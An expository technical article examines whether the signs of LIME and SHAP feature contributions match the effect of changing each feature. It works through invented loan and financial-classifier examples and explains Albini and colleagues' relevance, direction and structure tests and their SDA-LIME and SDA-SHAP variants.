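# Whether LIME and SHAP contributions move a prediction in the direction they claim

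## What the sign of a LIME or SHAP contribution says

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017) are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Both take a trained model and one input to it, and return a number for each feature of that input, positive for some features and negative for others. Neither needs access to the inside of the model, so they work on any model a user can query, and both are very widely used. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that cited the original LIME article by January 2025 in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME's variants.

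Take a lender whose software estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. Such software is a probabilistic classifier: for a given input it computes a probability for each possible outcome, and its prediction is the outcome with the highest probability. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose the software considers only whether the applicant owns a home and whether a guarantor backs the loan. It gives these probabilities of repayment:

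| | Guarantor | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Does not own a home | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The figures are invented but plausible. A guarantor helps an applicant without property, while a homeowner who still needs a guarantor may have some other problem.

An applicant with both a home and a guarantor gets 0.60, so the software predicts repayment. A local explanation concerns only that prediction. LIME or SHAP would give two contributions, one for the home and one for the guarantor. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gives the example of a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

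In the table, owning a home lowered this applicant's probability. With the guarantor but without the home, the probability is 0.70 instead of 0.60. Yet LIME at its default width gives home ownership a positive contribution, and so does SHAP if homes and guarantors are equally common and unrelated among past applicants. Readers often take that plus sign to mean that owning a home raised this applicant's probability.

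### How LIME arrives at a coefficient

LIME first makes up variants of the input by altering some of its features; the default number is 5,000. It queries the model for a prediction on each variant. It then weights the variants by their closeness to the real input, and fits a linear model to the weighted predictions, choosing the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w\cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

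Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for the variant $z$, $\pi_x(z)$ is the variant's weight, and $z'$ is a simplified description of the variant. A long list of coefficients would explain little, so Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of nonzero coefficients. They selected the features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. The contributions are the coefficients from a least-squares refit on the selected features.

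A coefficient in a linear model gives the change in the fitted prediction when its variable increases by one. Its meaning therefore depends on the variable, and the variable in $z'$ is usually not the feature itself. For text, an entry of $z'$ is 1 if the variant keeps a certain word and 0 if it drops the word, so the coefficient compares texts with the word to texts without it. For tables of numbers, the software by default cuts each feature into four bins at its quartiles, then records a 1 if the variant falls in the same bin as the real input and a 0 otherwise.

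Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out where the fit settles as the number of variants grows. When the weighting is so wide that all variants count almost equally, the coefficient of feature $j$ is

$$\frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{same bin on } j] - \mathbb{E}[f]\Bigr)$$

where $p$ is the number of bins. A little algebra turns this into something plainer: the average prediction for variants in the input's own bin, minus the average for variants in all the other bins.

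This is different from a slope in the feature. Suppose the probability of repayment rises steadily with income. Applicants in the lowest quarter of incomes get a negative coefficient for income and those in the highest quarter get a positive one, although an extra thousand a year would raise that probability by the same amount for both groups. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, had already noted that binning breaks the obvious link between LIME and the model's gradient. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) still classes LIME as an approximation to the gradient, a description that fits the versions without binning better than the default one.

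The loan case has yes-or-no features and needs no bins. Suppose LIME draws its variants evenly from the four cells of the table. The coefficient for the home then mixes two comparisons: owning a home changes the probability by −0.10 among applicants with a guarantor and by +0.50 among those without. Write $\rho$ for the weight of a variant that differs from the applicant in one feature, where an identical variant has weight 1. The coefficient comes to

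$$\frac{-0.10 + 0.50\,\rho}{1+\rho}$$

At the software's default width for two features, $\rho$ is about 0.72, which gives roughly +0.15. The sign turns negative, matching what happens when this applicant loses her home, only if somebody narrows the weighting until $\rho$ falls below 0.2. Garreau and von Luxburg proved more generally that a coefficient can be zero at certain widths. The sign therefore depends partly on a setting that the applicant never sees. It also depends partly on chance, because LIME draws its variants at random, and Knab and colleagues list disagreement between repeated runs among its known faults.

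### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a rule for sharing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put features in the place of players. They need a value function $v(S)$, the prediction one would expect if one knew only the features in the set $S$. With $N$ for the set of all features and $d$ for their number, the contribution of feature $i$ is

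$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket holds the change in the expected prediction when one learns feature $i$ after the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly those features come before $i$. The contribution of feature $i$ is therefore the average of this change over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

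Most classifiers cannot run with a feature missing, so $v(S)$ has to fill the gap with values from a background, typically a sample of past applicants. There are two main ways to do it. The interventional value function draws the absent features without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The conditional value function, which some authors call observational, draws them only from background cases that agree with the known values:

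$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

*InstaSHAP* (2025) lists a further option beside these, which is to plug in one fixed reference value for each absent feature.

For the applicant with a home and a guarantor, assume that half of past applicants own a home, half have a guarantor, and the two are independent, so that both value functions agree. The expected prediction is 0.65 when neither feature is known, which is the mean of the four cells. It is 0.75 when only the home is known, 0.65 when only the guarantor is known, and 0.60 when both are known. The home adds 0.10 if it comes first and subtracts 0.05 if it comes after the guarantor, for an average of +0.025. The guarantor changes nothing if it comes first and subtracts 0.15 if it comes after the home, for an average of −0.075.

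Past applicants would hardly be so tidy. Say that 40% own a home and have no guarantor, 40% have a guarantor and no home, 10% have both and 10% neither. The two value functions now part company:

| Background and value function | Nothing known | Home known | Guarantor known | Both known | Contribution of home | Contribution of guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated features, either function | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | +0.025 | −0.075 |
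| Correlated features, interventional | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| Correlated features, conditional | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.60 | +0.01 | −0.15 |

The classifier and the applicant are the same in every row, and the sign beside "owns a home" changes twice.

Researchers have disagreed about which value function is right almost since SHAP appeared. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and approximated them with interventional ones by assuming that features are independent. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the interventional version is the correct definition. Their example is a model that outputs its first feature, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, where the two features are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For an input of ones, the conditional version gives both features +0.25,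 although the model ignores $x_2$. The interventional version gives $x_1$ the whole +0.50 and $x_2$ nothing. Their argument is causal. They want to explain what the program outputs when somebody sets its inputs, and setting one input doesn't change the others, even if the features are correlated in the world.

The same thing happens with real data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) cites a mortality model that did not take body mass index as an input. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. Sundararajan and Najmi also wrote in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) that conditional values are highly sensitive to sparse data.

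*Causal Shapley Values* (2020), by contrast, takes up an earlier argument that interventional values can mislead when features are highly correlated, and objects that changing one feature may change another in the real world. This objection matters for how repayment depends on owning a home. For the narrower question of whether a feature moves this model's output, Janzing and colleagues have the better case, since an input that the model ignores cannot move its output. But their choice of interventional values only guarantees that ignored features get a contribution of zero, and other contributions can still have the wrong sign. The first row of the table applies to both interventional and conditional values, and its plus sign is the opposite of the effect that owning a home has on this applicant's prediction.

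The sign of a Shapley value can also depend on whether it explains the model's probability, its log-odds or its accept-or-reject decision, as Kumar and Chandran (2021) found in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*. In the loan case, suppose the lender accepts anyone with a probability of 0.50 or above, and we explain the decision (1 for accept, 0 for reject) with the unrelated background. The guarantor's contribution changes from −0.075 for the probability to +0.125 for the decision, because the lender rejects only applicants with neither a home nor a guarantor.

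### What SHAP's axioms secure

In each row of the table the two contributions sum to the prediction minus the value with nothing known: in the first, 0.025 − 0.075 = 0.60 − 0.65. This is additivity, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

LIME offers no such guarantee. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression would return Shapley values if one dropped its complexity penalty and replaced its weights with a particular set they specified. Those weights are infinite when every feature is present and when none is, which forces the contributions to add up to the right total. But additivity fixes only the total, so a positive contribution that is too large for one feature can be offset by a negative contribution that is too large for another.

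Lundberg and Lee's other main axiom is consistency. Suppose that adding feature $i$ changes the output of model $f'$ by at least as much as it changes the output of model $f$, whichever other features are present. Then the contribution of $i$ must be at least as large for $f'$ as for $f$. If $f$ ignores $i$, the axiom guarantees that the contribution of $i$ to $f'$ is not negative, but only when adding $i$ never lowers the output of $f'$. In the loan case, adding the home raises the output by 0.10 in one order and lowers it by 0.05 in the other, so the axiom does not determine the sign of the home's contribution.

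"Consistency" has other meanings in this literature. Structural consistency means that an explanation uses only links that exist inside the model, which is unrelated to SHAP's consistency axiom. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) uses "consistency" for the requirement that two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. SHAP meets this requirement perfectly because its contributions are additive, but LIME does not.

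### Four readings of a plus sign

A person might interpret a plus sign beside a feature in at least four ways, which the following sections discuss in turn.

The most natural reading of a positive contribution is that changing this feature alone would lower the probability. Someone who wants to act on an explanation needs this reading to be correct. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* (Albini, Rago and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient who learns that a high value on a blood test is among the reasons for a prediction of disease. The patient works to bring the value down, but the prediction doesn't change. The paper's direction test makes the reading exact by checking every alternative value of the feature. In the loan case, home ownership fails this test, and its contribution of +0.025 has the wrong sign.

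Some classifiers work in stages, and the sign of a contribution may describe only its effect on the next stage. Suppose the first stage estimates the probability of repayment but passes only a verdict, "likely to repay" or "unlikely to repay", to the second, which combines it with the size of the loan to estimate the chance of approval. Losing the home raises this applicant's probability of repayment from 0.60 to 0.70. The verdict is "likely" both times, so the chance of approval does not change. A negative sign for home ownership would correctly describe its effect on the probability of repayment, but would mislead anyone who read it as the effect on approval.

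A reader may also want a plus sign to hold for similar people, meaning that the feature acts positively throughout a neighbourhood of the input. Among applicants who differ from this one only in the guarantor, owning a home lowers the probability for some and raises it for others, so neither sign would be right for all of them. With numerical features, a neighbourhood can be small enough that the feature acts in one direction throughout it, even if larger changes have the opposite effect. If the probability of repayment rises with age up to fifty and then falls, age acts positively for applicants close to forty, but changing a forty-year-old's age to eighty might still lower her probability.

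The remaining reading is the one that matches SHAP's formula: the feature accounts for a positive share of the difference between this prediction and a baseline. This reading can disagree with the others even in a linear model without interactions. With independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the contribution there as $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$, the model's weight times the distance from the average. Suppose each extra thousand of income adds 0.01 to the probability, and an applicant earns 24 thousand where the average is 30. Her income contributes −0.06, even though more income raises the probability for every applicant. A raise to 34 thousand would add 0.10 and a cut to 20 thousand would subtract 0.04, so no single sign describes every change to her income. The −0.06 correctly describes how she compares with the average applicant, and it would turn positive if the lender compared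 her with a background of people who earn less than she does.

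## Three formal tests of an explanation against its classifier

Anyone who can query a classifier can check the first of these readings by changing the feature, leaving the rest of the input alone, and looking at the new probability. Albini, Rago and colleagues (2022) formally defined this check and two related ones in *Descriptive accuracy in explanations*, and extended the work in a 2023 paper. They took the term "descriptive accuracy" from Murdoch and colleagues (2019), who used it for how well an explanation captures the relationships a model has learned. Albini and colleagues split it into three properties. The relevance test (their "naive" descriptive accuracy) requires a feature in the explanation to have some effect on the prediction. The direction test ("dialectical") requires that effect to match the sign the explanation gives the feature, and the structure test ("structural") requires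 the explanation to keep to the links inside the model.

The definitions cover classifiers whose features take a limited number of values, so a feature such as age has to be divided into bands. For an input $x$, $\omega$ is the outcome that the classifier predicts and $P(\omega \mid x)$ is the probability of that outcome. A plus sign always means a contribution towards the predicted outcome, so if the lender's software predicts default, a plus sign beside "no guarantor" means a contribution towards default.

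The tests use only the sign of each contribution, not its size. Albini and colleagues sort the features in a LIME or SHAP output into two lists, one for positive contributions and one for negative. A feature with a contribution of zero appears on neither list.

### Relevance and direction

Let $x_{i\to v}$ be the input $x$ with feature $i$ set to the value $v$ and everything else unchanged. Feature $i$ passes the relevance test if

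$$P(\omega \mid x_{i\to v}) \neq P(\omega \mid x)\quad\text{for at least one } v \neq x_i$$

A single alternative value with a tiny effect is enough to pass the test, even if the predicted outcome stays the same. This makes the test much weaker than the requirement for a counterfactual explanation, which must provide a change to the input that leads to a different outcome.

The direction test covers every alternative value. A feature on the positive list passes if

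$$P(\omega \mid x_{i\to v}) < P(\omega \mid x)\quad\text{for every } v \neq x_i$$

and a feature on the negative list passes if the inequality points the other way for every $v$. A tie counts as a failure.

This condition is demanding because a feature can pass as positive only if its current value makes the predicted outcome more probable than any other value would. Suppose the lender sorts incomes into ten bands. For a given applicant, at most one band can pass as positive and at most one as negative. If her income is in any of the other eight, a contribution of either sign fails. A yes-or-no feature has only one alternative value, so its contribution fails only if switching to that value has no effect or the opposite of the effect the sign implies.

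Whatever passes the direction test also passes the relevance test, because if every alternative lowers the probability, at least one alternative changes it. The reverse doesn't hold. In the loan case, owning a home fails the direction test but passes the relevance test, because losing the home changes the probability.

Neither test penalises omissions, so an explanation that lists nothing passes both. Albini and colleagues contrast this with Sensitivity, a pair of requirements that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017 for explanations of neural networks. One requires a feature to have a nonzero contribution if the input differs from a baseline only in that feature and the two predictions differ. This keeps readers from missing a feature that matters, while the relevance test keeps them from acting on an irrelevant one.

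### Support and attack

The tests draw on argumentation theory, the study of how arguments bear on one another. Stephen Toulmin's 1958 model divides an argument into a claim, the data offered for it, and a warrant that connects the two. Albini and colleagues treat the prediction as the claim and the listed features as the data, and the relevance test checks that the classifier's behaviour supplies a warrant. They base the direction test on bipolar argumentation frameworks, which Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex set out in 2005. In these frameworks, arguments can attack or support one another. Theories that also grade the strength of arguments usually impose a monotonicity condition, under which a supporter strengthens its target and an attacker weakens it. In a workshop talk, Potyka, Yin and Toni applied one such condition, which they credit to Amgoud and Ben-Naim, to classifiers. It says that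 a supporting feature should increase confidence in the class and an attacking feature should decrease it.

Rago, Albini and colleagues stated the direction test before it had its current name. In *Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2020), they called it "dialectical monotonicity" and showed that neither LIME nor SHAP guarantees it. They wrote that they believed people naturally expect explanations to be monotonic, but argumentation theory cannot establish what people expect.

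### A classifier with four yes-or-no features

Albini and colleagues illustrate the tests with an invented financial classifier. Its four features can each be + or −: the company's share price trend ($s$), a devaluation of the currency ($d$), a healthy housing market ($h$) and a negative news cycle ($n$). The classifier first uses $d$, $h$ and $n$ to decide whether consumer confidence will drop ($c$). It sets $c$ to + when $n$ is +, or when $d$ is + and $h$ is −. It then combines $c$ with $s$ to get the probability of a problematic external event ($e$):

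| Probability that $e$ is + | $c$ is + | $c$ is − |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ is + | 0.60 | 0 |
| $s$ is − | 1 | 0.35 |

Take the input with all four features at +. Because $n$ is +, so is $c$, and the event has a probability of 0.60. If all sixteen possible inputs are equally likely in the background, the average probability is 0.566. SHAP has to divide the difference of 0.034 among the four features, and exact computation gives these values, which add up to it apart from rounding:

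| Feature | Contribution | Probability after changing it alone | Relevance test | Direction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | −0.195 | 1 | passes | passes |
| $d$ | +0.026 | 0.60 | fails | fails |
| $h$ | −0.051 | 0.60 | fails | fails |
| $n$ | +0.255 | 0 | passes | passes |

The signs for $s$ and $n$ are right. Changing $d$ or $h$ alone does not change $c$, because $n$ keeps it at +. Albini and colleagues write that the probability stays at 1 when $d$ changes, but their table of the classifier gives 0.60; $d$ fails the test with either value. They discuss only $d$, although $h$ fails in the same way and has a contribution about twice as large.

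SHAP credits $d$ because it also considers situations in which $h$ and $n$ are still unknown. The credit depends on what is known when $d$ comes up in the order:

| Known before $d$ | Share of all orders | Expected probability before | Expected probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/4 | 0.566 | 0.644 | +0.078 |
| Only $s$ | 1/12 | 0.375 | 0.450 | +0.075 |
| $h$, $n$ or both, with or without $s$ | 2/3 | varies | same as before | 0 |

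Weighting the changes by their shares gives $0.078/4 + 0.075/12 \approx 0.026$. Once $n$ is known to be +, $c$ is + regardless of $d$, and once $h$ is known to be +, $c$ depends only on $n$. All of $d$'s credit therefore comes from inputs in which $h$ and $n$ are both −, the only ones where $d$ decides the value of $c$. There, switching $d$ from − to + raises the probability of the event from 0 to 0.60 if $s$ is +, and from 0.35 to 1 if $s$ is −. The input SHAP is supposed to explain differs from these inputs in at least two features.

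Interventional SHAP's guarantee for features that the model ignores doesn't help here, because the classifier does use $d$, only not at this input.

LIME makes the same mistake on this classifier. Suppose it draws its variants evenly from the sixteen inputs, and each changed feature multiplies a variant's weight by $\rho$, as in the loan case. With many variants and no cap on the number of coefficients, the coefficient of $d$ settles at

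$$\frac{\rho^2\,(0.60 + 0.65\,\rho)}{(1+\rho)^3}$$

This is positive for every $\rho$ above zero. Narrowing the weighting makes the coefficient smaller but never removes it.

Albini and colleagues showed in a different way that LIME can fail. They added spurious features to trained classifiers and found that LIME gave these features nonzero contributions. This shows that LIME has no guarantee, but the failure is milder than the one above. If LIME varies the features independently, the coefficient of a feature that the model ignores tends to zero as the number of variants grows. The nonzero values were thus probably sampling noise, which more variants would reduce, whereas more variants would only bring the coefficient of $d$ closer to its positive limit.

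They also report that the approximate implementations of SHAP, which people use because exact values take too long to compute, fail the relevance test on real classifiers. Approximation error may add to the problem, but exact values also fail on the toy classifier.

### The links inside the model

The structure test requires a structural description, which lists the direct links between variables and which nobody can get by querying the model. The variables with a link into $V$ are the parents of $V$, and their values must completely determine how the classifier evaluates $V$. In a Bayesian network classifier, which represents probabilistic dependencies as a graph, the parents come from the graph. In a chain of classifiers, where one classifier's verdict is an input to the next, the description comes from how the classifiers connect, even if nobody can see inside them.

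The toy classifier is such a chain. Its structural description has five links: from $d$, $h$ and $n$ to $c$, and from $s$ and $c$ to $e$. An explanation can now consist of links, with a list $R_+$ of positive ones and a list $R_-$ of negative ones. With $SD$ for the structural description, the explanation passes the structure test if

$$R_+ \cup R_- \subseteq SD$$

The other two tests also apply to links. They change the variable at the start of the link, hold the other inputs to the end variable fixed, and check how the probability of the end variable's current value changes. If the classifier computes the starting variable, as with $c$, the tests set it to each of its other values. Setting $c$ to − while $s$ stays at + lowers the probability of the event from 0.60 to 0, so a positive link from $c$ to $e$ passes.

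Passing the structure test neither guarantees nor rules out passing the others. At the input with every feature at +, the toy classifier provides examples of each combination:

| Claimed link | Structure test | Relevance test | Direction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ to $c$, positive | passes | passes | passes |
| $n$ to $e$, positive | fails | passes | passes |
| $s$ to $e$, positive | passes | passes | fails |
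| $d$ to $c$, positive | passes | fails | fails |
| $d$ to $e$, positive | fails | fails | fails |

The second row is true of the inputs and outputs, since the probability of the event would be 0 without the negative news cycle. It fails the structure test because $n$ affects $e$ only through $c$. The fourth row passes the structure test because the classifier has a link from $d$ to $c$, but it is false of the inputs and outputs. With $h$ and $n$ at +, the probability that $c$ is + stays at 0.60 whether $d$ is + or −.

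The test results for the feature $h$ depend on which stage is being explained. Changing $h$ to − raises the probability that $c$ is + from 0.60 to 1, so a negative link from $h$ to $c$ passes all three tests. But the verdict on $c$ is + both times, and the second stage receives only the verdict, so a negative link from $h$ to $e$ fails all three.

Ordinary LIME and SHAP connect each feature directly to the outcome. They are guaranteed to pass the structure test only if the model has a direct link from every feature to every outcome it predicts, as a naive Bayes classifier does. SDA-LIME and SDA-SHAP follow the model's links instead, so they are guaranteed to pass the structure test, but not the other two.

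Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should depend on a model's internal structure. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed, along with Sensitivity, that two networks with the same outputs for all inputs should receive the same attributions. The toy classifier can also be written as a single table with sixteen columns, and Albini and colleagues present it both ways. They regard the requirement of identical attributions as partly questionable, because a developer who is debugging a model may want to see how it reached its output. This is a good reason for a developer, but it doesn't apply to a loan applicant who wants to know what would change her result, because two models with identical outputs would give her the same result after any change she could make.

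### Opposite and mixed effects

In the toy classifier, acting on the signs of the contributions of $d$ and $h$ would not make a person's result worse, because changing either feature alone does nothing. Contributions can also be wrong in more harmful ways. The next two cases are invented illustrations and do not come from the work of Albini and colleagues.

For the first, take the table of repayment probabilities from the loan case and lower one entry, the probability for applicants with neither a home nor a guarantor, from 0.40 to 0.10. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the home as the first feature, the classifier is

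$$f(1,1)=0.6,\quad f(0,1)=0.7,\quad f(1,0)=0.9,\quad f(0,0)=0.1$$

The applicant has both a home and a guarantor, and all four combinations of having or lacking each are equally common in the background. The expected prediction is 0.575 if neither feature is known and 0.75 if only the home is known, so the home adds 0.175 if it comes first. It subtracts 0.05 if it comes after the guarantor. Its contribution is the average of these two changes, +0.0625, even though losing the home would raise this applicant's probability.

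In the original loan table the home's contribution was +0.025. The new table gives the wrong sign more weight, although nothing has changed for this applicant or for anyone who differs from her in one feature only. A general formula shows why. Let $a$ be the effect of the home among applicants who have a guarantor, like her, and $b$ its effect among those who do not. For two yes-or-no features and this background,

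$$\phi_{\text{home}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a+b}{4} + \frac{a}{2}\right) = \frac{3a+b}{8}$$

The direction test depends only on $a$, which is −0.10 here. SHAP gives $a$ three times the weight of $b$, but $b$ has risen from 0.50 to 0.80, which is enough to outweigh $a$. SHAP gives the wrong sign whenever $b$ has the opposite sign to $a$ and is more than three times as large. If $a$ is zero, the contribution is $b/8$, so a feature with no effect on this applicant can still get a positive or negative contribution, as $d$ did.

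LIME's coefficient for the home is now $(-0.10 + 0.80\rho)/(1+\rho)$. It is also positive unless $\rho$ is below 0.125, which requires a much narrower weighting than the default.

The second case needs a feature with three values. Suppose the probability of repayment depends only on an applicant's employment and is 0.881 with a permanent contract, 0.622 with a temporary one and 0.269 with none. The three values are equally common in the background data, and the applicant has a temporary contract. When only one feature matters, SHAP gives it the whole difference between the prediction and the average. To four decimals, this is 0.6225 − 0.5907, or about +0.032.

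Losing the contract would lower her probability, as the plus sign suggests, but a permanent contract would raise it, so neither sign is right for both changes. LIME compares her own value with the average over the other two, so its coefficient of about +0.048 has the same defect. A different background can change the sign of SHAP's contribution, but the new sign can also fail the direction test. If 70% of past applicants had permanent contracts, 20% temporary ones and 10% none, the contribution would be about −0.15, which is wrong about losing the contract.

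Rago and colleagues saw that their strict condition would reject many features of this kind. For variables with many possible values, they warned, it might leave an explanation with nothing in it except the prediction. They therefore also defined a weaker version, in which a feature counts as a supporter if the current probability is higher than the average over the alternative values:

$$P(\omega \mid x) > \frac{\sum_{v\neq x_i} p(v)\,P(\omega \mid x_{i\to v})}{\sum_{v\neq x_i} p(v)}$$

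Here $p(v)$ is the prior probability of the value $v$. The average over the alternatives is 0.575 in the employment case, so the temporary contract counts as a supporter. The strict and weak versions agree for yes-or-no features because these have only one alternative to average. The weak version would therefore catch the wrong sign for home ownership, where the single alternative has a probability of 0.70.

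The comparison separates two kinds of averaging that SHAP combines. SHAP averages over the values the feature itself might have taken, which produces the misleading sign for the temporary contract. It also averages over values of the other features, which produces the wrong signs for home ownership and for $d$ and $h$ in the toy classifier. The weak version of the direction test allows only the first kind.

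A nonzero contribution can therefore fail the direction test in three ways:

| Failure | What happens when the feature alone changes | Example | Relevance test | Correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | The probability stays the same for every alternative value | $d$ and $h$ in the toy classifier | fails | none, since the effect is zero |
| Opposite effect | Every alternative moves the probability against the sign | Owning a home | passes | the other sign |
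| Mixed effect | The alternatives do not all act in the same way | A temporary contract | passes | none |

A mixed effect includes the case where one alternative value lowers the probability and another leaves it unchanged. Only features with three or more values can have a mixed effect.

The relevance test detects only the first failure, which is the least harmful to someone who acts on the explanation. If a feature has the opposite effect, reversing the sign would correct the explanation, and if it has no effect, a contribution of zero would. If the effect is mixed, neither sign is correct, and zero would wrongly suggest that the feature doesn't matter. DARX keeps only links that pass the direction test, so it leaves such a feature out. An explanation that included it would have to specify the comparison. For example, with a temporary contract, this applicant's probability is 0.35 higher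 than with no contract and 0.26 lower than with a permanent one.

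## Applying LIME and SHAP along the links of the model

An explanation can get the sign of every contribution right and still misdescribe how the model reached its output. Rago and colleagues describe a classifier that takes the wind, temperature and air pressure, and predicts whether it is raining and whether somebody will play outside. It predicts rain from the temperature and pressure, then predicts play from the wind, the temperature and its rain prediction. An explanation that connects every input directly to every output would include a link from wind to rain, although the wind cannot influence this classifier's rain prediction.

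Interventional SHAP would give that link a weight of zero, so including it does little harm. The link from pressure to play better illustrates the problem. With low wind, a medium temperature and low pressure, the classifier predicts rain and no play, and raising the pressure to high changes both predictions. A direct link from pressure to play therefore describes the inputs and outputs correctly, but it leaves out the rain. A reader who sees the rain prediction can check it by looking outside. Similarly, a loan applicant can dispute a lender's intermediate prediction that she is unlikely to repay only if the explanation includes it.

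Rago and colleagues expect intermediate variables to be useful in medical diagnosis, where Bayesian network classifiers are common. One of their test networks, Child, computes 13 variables, including a disease, from 7 observations. In that network 64% of the links run between two computed variables, so an explanation that connects only inputs to outputs shows none of them. Following the links may also suit the way people reason. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013), a paper on explaining Bayesian networks, observes that people appear to trace the effect of evidence from one node to the next.

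This is the argument for the structure test. The test also poses a risk to whoever runs the model, because people who know the model's inner workings may find it easier to manipulate, as Albini and colleagues acknowledge.

### The procedure

SDA-LIME and SDA-SHAP need the structural description before they can start. For a Bayesian network classifier, the parents of a computed variable are its Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others irrelevant to it once their values are known. The procedure of Albini and colleagues then runs as follows:

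1. Find every computed variable whose parents are all features of the input.
2. Treat each such variable and its parents as a small classifier of its own. Apply LIME or SHAP to it, and assign each parent's contribution to the link from that parent to the variable.
3. Mark the variable as covered.
4. Find the computed variables whose parents are all either features or covered variables, and explain them in the same way. A covered parent enters with the value that the classifier computed for it. Repeat until every computed variable is covered.

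The procedure puts links with a positive weight into $R_+$ and links with a negative weight into $R_-$. It never calculates a weight for a link outside the structural description, so its explanations always pass the structure test. The description must have no loops, because if two variables were each other's parents, neither could be processed until the other had been.

Working in stages can also greatly reduce the computation SHAP requires. Exact SHAP values for a model with 20 features require evaluating the value function on $2^{20}$ sets of features, which is over a million. If the model consists of four stages with five features each and a final stage that combines their four outputs, SDA-SHAP needs only $4\cdot 2^5 + 2^4 = 144$ sets.

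None of this helps somebody who can only query the model, because many different internal arrangements could produce the same outputs. The cautious way to describe a black box is to link every feature directly to every outcome, and with that description SDA-LIME and SDA-SHAP are the same as LIME and SHAP. Albini and colleagues suggest that researchers might extract causal models from neural networks to use as structural descriptions, but they leave this to future work, so for now the description has to come from whoever built the model.

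### The toy chain in two steps

The invented financial classifier shows what the procedure changes. Its first stage computes whether consumer confidence will drop ($c$) from the currency devaluation ($d$), the housing market ($h$) and the news cycle ($n$). These are the probabilities it gives for $c$ being +:

| | $n$ is + | $n$ is − |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ is +, $d$ is + | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| $h$ is +, $d$ is − | 0.60 | 0 |
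| $h$ is −, $d$ is + | 1 | 0.60 |
| $h$ is −, $d$ is − | 1 | 0.35 |

The input again has every feature at +. SDA-SHAP explains $c$ from its three parents, and then explains the external event ($e$) from the share price trend ($s$) and $c$. Albini and colleagues report these weights:

| Link | SDA-SHAP weight | Probability that the end variable is +, before and after changing the start variable | Direction test |
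|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ to $c$ | +0.04 | 0.60, 0.60 | fails |
| $h$ to $c$ | −0.19 | 0.60, 1 | passes |
| $n$ to $c$ | +0.18 | 0.60, 0.35 | passes |
| $s$ to $e$ | −0.19 | 0.60, 1 | passes |
| $c$ to $e$ | +0.31 | 0.60, 0 | passes |

Ordinary SHAP wrongly gave $h$ a negative contribution to $e$, whereas SDA-SHAP correctly gives it a negative contribution to $c$. But SDA-SHAP still gives $d$ a positive contribution, although changing $d$ leaves the probability of $c$ at 0.60.

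The reason is the same as before. If all eight combinations of $d$, $h$ and $n$ are equally likely in the background, the expected probability of $c$ is 0.5625. In a third of the orders, $d$ comes first and raises this probability by 0.075. In a sixth, $d$ comes after $h$ but before $n$ and raises it by 0.0875. Once $n$ is known, $d$ adds nothing. The weight is therefore $0.075/3 + 0.0875/6 \approx 0.04$, and all of it comes from inputs in which the news is not negative.

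In ordinary SHAP, the credit for $d$ came only from inputs in which $h$ and $n$ were both −. In SDA-SHAP, it also comes from inputs with $h$ at + and $n$ at −, where $d$ raises the probability of $c$ from 0 to 0.35 without changing the verdict. Following the links therefore adds a source of misleading credit for $d$.

SDA-LIME has the same problem. Suppose it draws its variants evenly from the eight inputs, multiplies a variant's weight by $\rho$ for each changed feature, and keeps every coefficient. With many variants, the coefficient for the link from $d$ to $c$ settles at

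$$\frac{\rho\,(0.35 + 0.25\,\rho)}{(1+\rho)^2}$$

which is positive for every $\rho$ above zero. Narrowing the weighting helps less than it did for ordinary LIME. At $\rho = 0.1$ the coefficient is about 0.031, compared with 0.005 for ordinary LIME's coefficient for $d$, although the two measure effects on different outputs.

Albini and colleagues state as a proposition that, of the three tests, SDA-LIME and SDA-SHAP are guaranteed to pass only the structure test. Both methods apply ordinary LIME or SHAP within each stage, so they have all the same faults. For example, if the first stage of a lender's software is the repayment table from the loan case, SDA-SHAP gives the link from home ownership to repayment the same weight of +0.025, which has the wrong sign.

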